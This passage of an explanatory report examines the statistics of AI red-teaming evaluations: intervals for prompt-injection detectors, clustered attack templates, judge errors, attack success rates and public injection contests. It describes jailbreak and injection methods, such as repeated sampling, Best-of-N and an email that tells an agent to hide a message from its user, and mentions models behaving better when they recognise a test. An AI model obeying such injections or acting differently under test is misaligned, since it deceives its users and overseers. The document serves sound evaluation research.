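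Her 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 75 percent, where the detector misses one attack in four, to about 99.9 percent, where it misses about one in 800.

Many studies use a simpler formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For a share p of n cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. For a detector that catches 19 of 20 attacks, the formula gives an interval of 85 to 105 percent, which extends past the maximum possible score of 100 percent.

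Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on thousands of simulated datasets of 3 to 100 questions each. With 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true score 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The researchers recommend either the Wilson interval, which was designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every score from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Both give about 76 to 99 percent for the developer's 19 out of 20. The simulations also drew true scores evenly from that range, which favored the Bayesian method. When the researchers drew the scores differently, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the simple formula.

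The disagreement with Miller is mostly about small tests, since his formula is meant for evaluations with a large number of questions. Many security tests are much smaller. In the Agent-Sentry study, one version of the tool allowed 4 of the shopping agent's 11 harmless sessions. The exact confidence interval around that 36 percent runs from 11 to 69 percent.

### When nothing fails

The simple formula fails when the detector catches every case. Its standard error is then zero, so it gives an interval of 100 to 100 percent, even for a test with three cases.

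A better bound takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose the detector misses a share p of attacks, and the cases are independent. The chance that it misses none of n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance is down to 5 percent, since a higher miss rate would make a clean result even less likely. So:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

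When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the detector had caught all 20 emails, its miss rate could still be as high as 15 percent by this rule, or 14 percent by the exact calculation.

The same rule applies to harmful answers from a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answer to any of the 520 requests Kaur counts in AdvBench. The upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. A single harmful answer would raise the bound to about 0.9 percent.

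The rule also gives the number of harmless cases needed to test a detector. If one session in a thousand contains an attack, the combined detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study would need a false-positive rate below about 0.08 percent for half its alerts to be real. To show this with 95 percent confidence, its developers would have to run it on about 3,750 independent harmless sessions with no false alarms.

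### Forty attacks from eight templates

Next, the developer writes eight attack templates, such as an urgent request from a stressed colleague, and makes five versions of each by changing the names and the tone. The detector catches all 40. If the 40 results are independent, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is 7.2 percent. But if the detector always treats the five versions of a template alike, she has effectively run only eight trials, and the bound is 31 percent.

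The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians describe it with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between templates. At 0, two versions of a template are no more alike in their results than any two attacks, and at 1 they always give the same result. With m versions of each template, clustering multiplies the variance of the measured rate by the design effect:

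design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attacks that would measure the rate about as precisely. The table shows it for eight templates:

| Versions per template | Attacks | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 29 | 13 | 10 |
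| 50 | 400 | 68 | 16 | 11 |
| No limit | No limit | 80 | 16 | 11 |

The effective number of trials can't exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, however many versions she adds. At a correlation of 0.5, the 360 attacks added between the second and third rows raise the effective number by only about two or three. Extra paraphrases only make the measurement of the same eight templates more precise. If she instead wrote 40 independent templates and used each once, she would have 40 effective trials.

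Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this reasoning on real results, though from mathematics and coding rather than security. The mathematics benchmark makes many versions of each school problem, or template, by changing its details. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much a small mathematics model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10 templates of 10 versions each. Part of that difference arose because 100 templates were a large share of those available, so the draws overlapped. Templates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation (0.74 in the table). Going from five to ten versions of each template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2 percent.

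In the ten-template tests, the ordinary 95 percent interval contained the true score 51 percent of the time. Its width had hardly changed, because the formula uses the number of problems but not which templates they came from.

Clustering mattered less for the coding tasks, which came from 12 software projects. The project accounted for only about 3 to 4 percent of the variation in a typical system's results, so 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. These two benchmarks don't show what the correlation would be for a set of prompt injections. It might be higher for a detector that matches wording, if it treats most paraphrases alike, than for one that is sensitive to small changes.

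The developer can't estimate the correlation from her 40 catches, because the results don't vary between or within templates. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for results that vary together within a group. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary standard error. But both are zero when every attack is caught. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked at every size they tried.

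Results from other systems can supply the missing estimate. On the coding benchmark, Qiu used results from three earlier systems to predict how much concentrating the tasks would increase the spread for a typical new system, with a median error of 1 percent. The developer could run some older, weaker detectors on her attacks and check whether their misses cluster by template. However, the correlation varied considerably between coding systems, so an estimate from old detectors can help her plan but may be wrong for her own detector.

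What counts as an independent source depends on the claim. AgentDojo has at most 97 independent sources for a claim about new user tasks and at most 27 for a claim about new attacker goals. For a claim about new attack wording there are about five, because nearly every compromised run that Abbasi and colleagues used contains one of the same five strings.

### Prompts or responses?

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how a count can become ambiguous. According to Kaur, the company tested the model on 328 prompts held out from training, and the scoring method judged four responses more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share of prompts that draw such a response is 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

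But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. A company that wants to estimate how often its users will see a harmful response needs the rate per response. Kaur points out that the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20, a rate of 0.24 to 1.2 percent. Dividing the four prompts by the 1,640 responses gives the lowest figure in that range, but it assumes that each flagged prompt produced exactly one harmful response. The card contradicts this assumption, because it reports that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its responses.

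Even with the missing count, the 1,640 responses would not be independent trials, because the five answers to each prompt form a cluster, much like five versions of one template. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each prompt and then calculating the standard error across prompts, which keeps n at 328.

Repeated answers are still useful because they reduce the variance that comes from the model's randomness. In an example by Miller, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per question cut the variance of the overall score by a third compared with one answer, and four cut it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Repetition doesn't reduce the variance at all for a detector that always gives the same verdict on the same text.

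The rate per prompt instead measures how many prompts can produce a harmful response within five tries. It may be more relevant to an attacker who can try a prompt several times, but the rate depends on the number of tries.

### What a clean result is worth

Kaur mainly examines how much a test without failures should change anyone's mind. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security vendor's laboratory. Kaur concludes that a well-chosen red-teaming campaign can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts, a conclusion that might suit a security company. But Kaur claims no new mathematics, and readers can check the calculations.

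The argument compares the hypothesis that the model has an unacceptable rate of harmful answers with the hypothesis that a new version has halved that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the earlier odds of the first hypothesis against the second by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate.

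For a test with 520 prompts and no harmful answers, the formula for a clean result gives:

| Unacceptable rate | Chance of a clean result | Chance if the rate is half that | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.073 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 |

Suppose a regulator starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely. If the unacceptable rate is 1 percent, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has that rate from 50 to about 7 percent. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1 percent, the probability falls only to about 44 percent, because a model with that rate would still pass 59.4 percent of the time. The test would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5 percent.

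How small the ratio should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, the ratio has to be 0.01 or less. This takes 915 prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1 percent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent. Kaur sets 100,000 prompts as the limit of what is feasible. With that many, a clean result can't even halve the odds that the model is unsafe if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014 percent. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are adequate for common harms but can't certify the absence of very rare ones.

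The abstract also claims that, for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is misleading without a detail that appears later in the paper. If the unacceptable rate is 1 percent, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers at that rate and about two or three at half that rate. One harmful answer is fewer than expected at either rate, so it is also evidence for the lower rate, though weaker evidence than a clean result. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1 percent, one harmful answer counts against the model, and this evidence is about 1.7 times as strong as the evidence from a clean result.

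### Testing Kaur's assumptions

The strength of the evidence depends on which rates are compared. If the alternative to a 1 percent rate is 0.1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the likelihood ratio of the same clean result falls from 0.073 to 0.009, which makes the evidence against the 1 percent rate about eight times as strong. The conclusion about rare harms still holds, because the ratio is 0.594 even when the alternative to a 0.1 percent rate is a model that never gives a harmful answer.

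Independence is a more doubtful assumption, because many AdvBench requests differ by only a few words. If the 520 prompts formed 52 groups of ten and the model always responded alike within a group, a model with a 0.1 percent harm rate would pass 95 percent of the time instead of 59.4 percent. The upper bound on the harm rate after a clean result would be 5.6 percent instead of 0.57 percent. Kaur acknowledges that clustering weakens a clean result, but the headline figures are not adjusted for it. The limit of 100,000 prompts is also generous, because a language model could write that many without producing close to 100,000 independent trials.

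The calculation also includes only the harm that the judge detects. If a judge misses half the harmful answers, a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent has a measured rate of 0.05 percent and passes 77 percent of the time. The harm rates are also assumptions. Kaur chose them partly from published estimates, which are sparse, so the table shows what would follow from a given rate but not which rate any model has.

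### Would the attack have worked on a weak system?

When a red-teaming tool attacks an email assistant and finds nothing, the assistant may be secure or the tool may be useless. To tell these apart, Kaur uses the probability that the red-teaming procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, q₁, and the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one, q₀. When the procedure fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur takes the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, ignores the minus sign and calls the result the procedure's discrimination, measured in bits.

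For example, if a procedure succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. To get as much evidence from fixed prompts that elicit harm at rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, a tester would need about 4,400 of them. If the procedure instead succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable systems, the ratio would be 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds, and a failure would provide little evidence. The success rate against unsafe systems is 90 percent in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how much evidence a failed attack provides. These numbers are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure a real procedure.

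Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. For the email assistant, this could be a version with its defences switched off that obeys injected instructions. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

The controls need enough trials too. Suppose the tool succeeds against 9 of 10 weak assistants and 1 of 10 sound ones. The exact intervals run from about 55 to 99.7 percent for q₁ and from 0.3 to 45 percent for q₀. With q₁ at its lower limit and q₀ at its upper limit, the likelihood ratio is about 0.8 instead of one-ninth, and a failed attack is hardly evidence that the assistant is sound. The controls also have to resemble the target. An assistant with no defences may be much easier to break than one with a subtle flaw, in which case q₁ is too high for the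 flaw that matters. Kaur raises the related problem of models that behave better when they recognise a test.

An adaptive campaign, in which each attempt builds on the reply to the last, is one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages. Kaur would count a second campaign as another trial if it starts afresh with a different operator or random seed. That may still overcount, because if the assistant has a filter that blocks the tool's only method, every campaign will fail for the same reason.

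### Comparing two tools

Showing that one system is better than another usually takes more trials than bounding the failure rate of one. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts and another to 0.5 percent. On 520 prompts each, they would be expected to give 5.2 and 2.6 harmful answers, and chance could easily hide or reverse the difference. Kaur calculates that this test has a 22.6 percent chance of detecting the difference, which is called its power. Raising the power to 80 percent takes about 3,679 prompts per model, if the test is allowed a 5 percent chance of declaring an improvement when there is none. The expected numbers of harmful answers are then about 37 and 18.

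That calculation treats the two models' answers as unrelated, as if each model had received its own random prompts. Testers usually give both models the same prompts, and some prompts are harder to resist than others. In the best case, the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails on, and about 1,200 prompts would be enough by the standard formula for paired data.

A paired comparison uses the cases on which two systems disagree. Here are two possible results for a pair of detectors on the same 100 attacks. In both, detector A catches 90 and detector B catches 82:

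| Attacks caught by | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 81 | 73 |
| A only | 9 | 17 |
| B only | 1 | 9 |
| Neither | 9 | 1 |

If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. In the first result, A is right in 9 of 10 disagreements. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that A is better at catching such attacks. In the second result, A is right in 17 of 26, which is weaker evidence because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 17 percent of the time. Readers can't tell these results apart if a study reports only 90 and 82 percent, so it should publish the result for every case.

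Miller also recommends pairing and gives a formula for the number of cases needed. In one example with plausible but invented values, a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a difference of three percentage points with 80 percent power. The example assumes a moderate correlation between the two systems' scores and no randomness in their answers, so a test of agents whose behaviour varies between runs would need more questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's formula for the paired difference also gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests, and they prefer a Bayesian version. Counting disagreements, as in the table, avoids the paired-difference formula.

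All of this assumes that the attacks are independent. If the 100 attacks came from ten templates, A's nine wins might all come from a single template, and the coin-toss calculation would be wrong. The developer also has to run both detectors on the same harmless cases, since recall alone can't show which detector is better.

### Which attacks does the interval describe?

The formulas for intervals assume a random sample from a larger group. Miller acknowledges that this is artificial and asks readers to suppose that an evaluation's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" collection. This assumption lets a researcher estimate a model's skill instead of its score on one list of questions.

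The developer wrote the 20 emails that occurred to her rather than choosing them at random. Her interval of 75 to 99.9 percent therefore describes only emails she might have written in the same way, with the same habits, and doesn't cover techniques she never thought of. StealthCup's organisers detected all the attacks they had planned, but an interval calculated from those attacks could not have covered the competitors' techniques that set off no alarm.

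A larger test doesn't remove this limit, because more cases from the same source only narrow the interval around that source's rate. Kaur shows that a clean result places no upper bound on harm in deployment unless the tester assumes some connection between the test prompts and the real ones. The harmful answers could all come from a kind of request that the test almost never includes, and Kaur found that the prompts in two benchmarks differ measurably from ordinary users' prompts.

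The interval can also be wrong for emails from the same source as the 20 in the test. If the developer adjusted the detector until it caught 19 of them, or dropped a few emails after seeing that the detector missed them, its score is higher than it would be on new emails. She needs new emails for the final test, and before seeing any results she has to decide how many to write.

She could replace the imaginary supply of cases with a real one by drawing at random from a larger collection, such as the submissions to the first phase of the LLMail-Inject contest. Her interval would then describe those submissions. But a persistent team could send hundreds of similar emails, so she should first draw teams at random and then take one email from each. The interval would then describe teams' typical attempts, not all the submissions.

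## When can two attack success rates be compared?

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, a new jailbreak succeeds 65 percent of the time and an older one 40 percent. Suppose each rate comes from thousands of independent trials, so chance can't explain the gap. The new jailbreak could still be no better, because the two rates may not measure the same thing.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on three choices. The first is the population of attack goals, such as all requests that would break a company's usage policy. The second is the conditions, including what the attacker knows, how many attempts she gets and how the target is set up. The third is the success criterion, or what the target must do for an attack to count. A test only approximates these choices, using a list of prompts in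 place of the population and a judge in place of the criterion.

Two attack success rates can be compared if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measure of its probability. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If researchers reported two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one, nobody would accept the comparison, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teaming studies often make this kind of mistake, but their examples come from a few well-cited papers and can't establish how often it happens.

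The criterion for a successful attack can differ between studies and even within one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts "partially successful" jailbreaks as successes, and a study that excluded them would get a lower rate from the same answers. In a contest on AgentDojo described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a human entrant's injection counted only if the agent also finished the user's task. The automated attacks in the same paper only had to achieve the attacker's goal. A person and a program with equally good injections could therefore get different rates.

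### One attempt or fifty

Researchers use "attack success rate" both for the chance that a single attempt succeeds and for the chance that at least one of several does. If an attack has a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent. With 392 attempts it is 98 percent.

The number 392 comes from a comparison published by Huang and colleagues, who introduced a jailbreak that leaves the request unchanged and samples many answers to it. They took eight answers at each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. A scoring model chose the most promising of the 392 answers, and a judge decided whether it counted as a success. For the rival method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, they took one answer per request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 89 percent for their method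 and 31 percent for the rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 tries, using the strings it had produced along the way.

To see how much the extra attempts mattered, they repeated the experiment with the same 100 prompts from the MaliciousInstruct set and drew 49 answers to each prompt under each setting. A single answer succeeded about 20 percent of the time under nearly every setting. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 was far higher under some settings and rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

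The share of prompts that succeed at least once in 49 answers depends on how the successes are spread across prompts, so it can rise while the single-answer success rate stays level. If 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the rest never do, both measures are 20 percent. If every prompt has a 20 percent chance of success on each answer, the single-answer rate is still 20 percent, but almost every prompt succeeds at least once in 49. Higher temperatures moved the model towards the second pattern. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. On the smaller 7B version, the single-answer rate rose more clearly with temperature.

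Repeating a plain request many times can work almost as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues and gave each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak. At least one of the 50 attempts succeeded for 83 percent of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study reached 88 percent with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a study that counts an attack as successful if any of 50 attempts succeeds should also report the success rate for 50 plain requests.

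### Easier goals and mislabelled ones

Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 prompts to break rules in AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, single attempts succeeded on 31 to 52 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, and on at least 80 percent in some categories. One adult-content prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model can answer it without violating those policies under any reasonable reading.

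Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in this category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. Several prompts asked whether the model could do something, without giving the details it would need to do it. Other readers might classify some of the ten differently, but too many are doubtful for the list to show that the models broke the policy at the reported rate.

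Harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful can inflate an attack success rate. Suppose a model complies with 10 percent of truly harmful requests and all harmless ones. The attack success rate would be 14.5 percent on a list where 5 percent of the prompts are harmless, and 37 percent on a list where 30 percent are. When two jailbreaks are tested on the same list, the harmless prompts raise both rates and narrow the gap between them. Harmless prompts can also create a gap between jailbreaks tested on different lists.

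Even correctly labelled goals can differ in difficulty. A higher success rate for adult content than for hate speech may mean that the model is weaker against adult-content requests, or that the prompts written for that category were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the two rates would make sense if each set of prompts represented the requests of that kind that users actually send.

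### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss successful attacks and count failed ones. For single attempts, the measured rate is:

measured rate = true rate × share of successes caught + (1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly counted

Suppose the true attack success rate is 5 percent, and the judge correctly identifies 90 percent of successes but wrongly counts 5 percent of failures as successes. The correctly identified successes contribute 4.5 percentage points and the miscounted failures contribute 4.75, so the measured rate is 9.25 percent. More than half of the reported successes are false. With the same judge, the measured rate would be 5 percent even for a system on which no attack succeeds.

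Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation to estimate the true rate. They subtract the share of failures wrongly counted as successes from the measured rate, then divide by the difference between the share of successes correctly counted and the share of failures wrongly counted. Here that gives (0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 5 percent. Researchers can estimate the two shares from a sample that people and the judge have both labelled.

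That sample adds its own uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge catches 90 percent of positive cases, wrongly counts 30 percent of negative ones as positive, and reports a rate of 30 percent, so the corrected rate is zero. A confidence interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 hand-labelled cases, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of others.

The correction also requires error rates that apply to the attack and system in question. If they differ between two attacks, the better attack can look worse:

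| | True success rate | Successes caught | Failures wrongly counted | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 5% | 90% | 5% | 9.25% |
| Attack B | 8% | 90% | 1% | 8.12% |

Reporting the judge's overall accuracy doesn't solve this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true attack success rate, 50 percent, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are still 46 and 60 percent, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system.

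Published results also show the ranking of two models reversing when the judge changes. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their jailbreak, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64 and 36 percent. Haiku looks safer under the first judge and Sonnet under the second, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was right.

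*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22 percent. (The paper attaches the 22 percent to the harmless answers, which its own counts contradict.)

One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks shown, but it came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. More attempts give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still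 appear to fail on 39.5 percent of requests after 50 attempts at each.

People labelled only flagged answers, so this correction can remove false successes but can't add successes the judge missed. The paper's title refers to four other judges, which did little better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers. That sample also contained only flagged answers, so it left out obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. The four judges would probably be more accurate on the full set of answers.

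### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks can show how often those attacks succeed, and perhaps how often similar ones would. But an adaptive attacker finds out what the defence blocks and writes different attacks, so her attacks depend on the defence.

The same five strings recur in the AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues studied. A filter that removed those strings would stop nearly all of the attacks in those runs, but an attacker could get past it by changing the wording. Similarly, StealthCup's competitors got past tools that had caught every planned attack.

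Published defences have generally done much worse against attackers who adapted to them than in their original evaluations, according to *The Attacker Moves Second*.

A test with a fixed list of attacks is more informative when the defence fails. An adaptive attacker can use the listed attacks too, so a high success rate suggests that the defence is also vulnerable to her. A low rate shows only that she would need other attacks. A claim about adaptive attackers therefore needs a test in which people or programs can respond to the defence, and a comparison of two defences needs attackers with similar skill, information and time.

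### What a public competition measures

Competitions supply attackers who adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, a company that sells red-teaming tools, ran the contest with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

The organisers built 41 scenarios in which an agent works for a user and reads one piece of text the attacker controls. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply hid that action from the user. Code checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

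Entrants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. These led to 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate was 3.2 percent per attempt or 12.8 percent per submission. They report rates per attempt, which count an attack as a failure if it worked but the entrant never submitted it.

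The contest produced several measures for each model, including these:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Success of 2,679 selected attacks, rerun afterwards | 2.5% | 45% |

The scenario counts leave out four scenarios from a trial round. Gemini's rate is 17 times Claude's when measured per attempt, but about three times Claude's when measured as the share of scenarios with at least one success. Claude received about 12,000 attempts. If entrants had spread these evenly over the 37 scenarios, and each attempt had the same 0.5 percent chance of success, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success instead of 13. Some scenarios evidently attracted more attempts than others, were easier, or both.

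The rerun's rates are much higher because it used attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model. Gemini had the highest rate in the contest, but in the rerun Qwen3 VL 235B (53 percent) and Nova 1 Premier (51 percent) had higher rates than Gemini.

The rate also depends on who takes part. Volunteers ranged from beginners to experts, and a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios with only small changes, and four of them each came from a single person. The same models could have had different rates if a few experts had stayed away or several thousand beginners had joined.

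Prizes influence what entrants try. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest that paid partly for the number and speed of successes. This gives entrants a reason to reuse a working attack on easy targets, which raises the success rate. The AgentDojo contest instead paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge. An entrant who trims a working prompt until it fails adds failures that have little to do with the model's security.

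Contest rules can also make attacks easier than in real use. Entrants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and the organisers asked developers to switch off their protective filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, since more skilled entrants could have succeeded more often under the same rules. The researchers make a safer claim when they warn against treating the rates as measures of security in deployment.

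The broad contrast between the most and least resistant models is better supported. Most models faced 130 to 160 people, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable during the contest. Anthropic proposed the contest and its models did best, but each entrant saw the models under random names, which makes favouritism by entrants less likely. Smaller differences are harder to interpret because the organisers disabled step-by-step "thinking" on most models but not on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Kimi K2. In the rerun, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30 percent of the time with thinking and 35 percent without it.

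Rates from different contests are even harder to compare. In the earlier contest, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4 percent of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall success rate of 12.7 percent, but that is per user session. The earlier contest also included direct requests to the agent, and its scenarios and models were different, so comparing either rate with the later contest's 3.2 percent doesn't show whether agents became safer.

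Counting any success would not have helped to rank the earlier contest's models, because every model failed at least once on every target behaviour.

### Where success rates remain useful

Developers can still learn a lot from a success rate if they keep the test the same. Suppose a developer runs the same 500 attacks on her email assistant after every update, with one attempt per attack and the same judge. If the judge catches 90 percent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5 percent of failed ones as successes, a fall in the true rate from 12 to 4 percent appears as a fall from 15.2 to 8.4 percent. Both measured rates are too high, but they correctly show a fall. If the judge's error rates stay constant, the measured change equals the true change multiplied by the difference between the share of successes it catches and the share of failures it miscounts, which is 0.85 here.

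The judge's error rates may not stay constant, because an update that changes how the assistant writes its refusals could change how often the judge misreads them. The developer should therefore check a sample by hand after each update. The list can also leak into training data. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a team that repeats a benchmark on a new version of a system without knowing that other developers had included the benchmark in its training data. The second score no longer measures the same ability, even though the procedure is identical. The organisers of the earlier contest planned a private leaderboard, updated through future competitions, to keep developers from fitting their models to known attacks.

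A fixed list also goes out of date as attackers find new methods. Dziemian and colleagues plan new scenarios and models for each round of their contest, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. New scenarios keep the attacks current, but a change in a model's rate between rounds could come from the scenarios or the entrants. A developer who replaces her own list can measure how much the new list changes the rate by running both lists on the same version of the assistant, with the same judge and number of attempts.

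## How closely do test prompts and attacks resemble those met in use?

Suppose a developer tests her email assistant against a list of 500 attacks and it resists them all. She has good reason to expect few hijacks if real attackers send the same kinds of email in the same proportions, but she has learned little about how the assistant will handle other kinds.

### Why a clean result doesn't carry over by itself

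An assistant's overall failure rate is an average over kinds of attack, weighted by how common each kind is:

failure rate = sum over all kinds of (share of attacks that are of this kind × failure rate on this kind)

Suppose the assistant resists every injection in English and obeys every injection in Portuguese. Only one in 10,000 attacks from the developer's source is in Portuguese, but half of the attacks her users receive are. The failure rate is then 0.01 percent on her source and 50 percent in use. A random sample of 500 from her source would contain no Portuguese attack about 95 percent of the time.

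This is why, as Kaur argues, a study can't infer anything about harm in use from a clean result without an assumption that links the test to real use. One such assumption is that no kind of attack is more than k times as common in use as in the test. No term in the sum can then grow by more than a factor of k, so the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate on the test source. If k is 10, the 0.57 percent bound from a clean run on 520 independent prompts becomes 5.7 percent in use. In the Portuguese example k is 5,000, which makes the bound useless. The developer can't work out k from her test, because k depends on what attackers send.

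She can also look for evidence that the assistant resists the attack itself and not only certain wordings of it. Kaur distinguishes "behavioral safety", the refusal of specific formulations, from "structural safety", which holds however someone words the request. Published attacks have got past refusals by putting requests in the past tense, translating them, encoding them or wrapping them in role-play. Kaur therefore recommends reporting success rates for held-out families of attack alongside those for known ones. A small gap between the two makes it more plausible that a result carries over, at least to the families that the study held out.

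### Benchmark prompts and ordinary queries

Kaur also measured how closely two benchmarks resemble ordinary use, comparing the 520 requests in AdvBench and the 400 in HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur scored similarity in two ways. The first, TF-IDF, compares the words and word pairs in two prompts and gives more weight to unusual ones. The second uses a small neural network to convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning.

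| Prompts compared | Similarity, TF-IDF | Similarity, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to users' queries. Both methods show this gap, so it is probably not just due to vocabulary.

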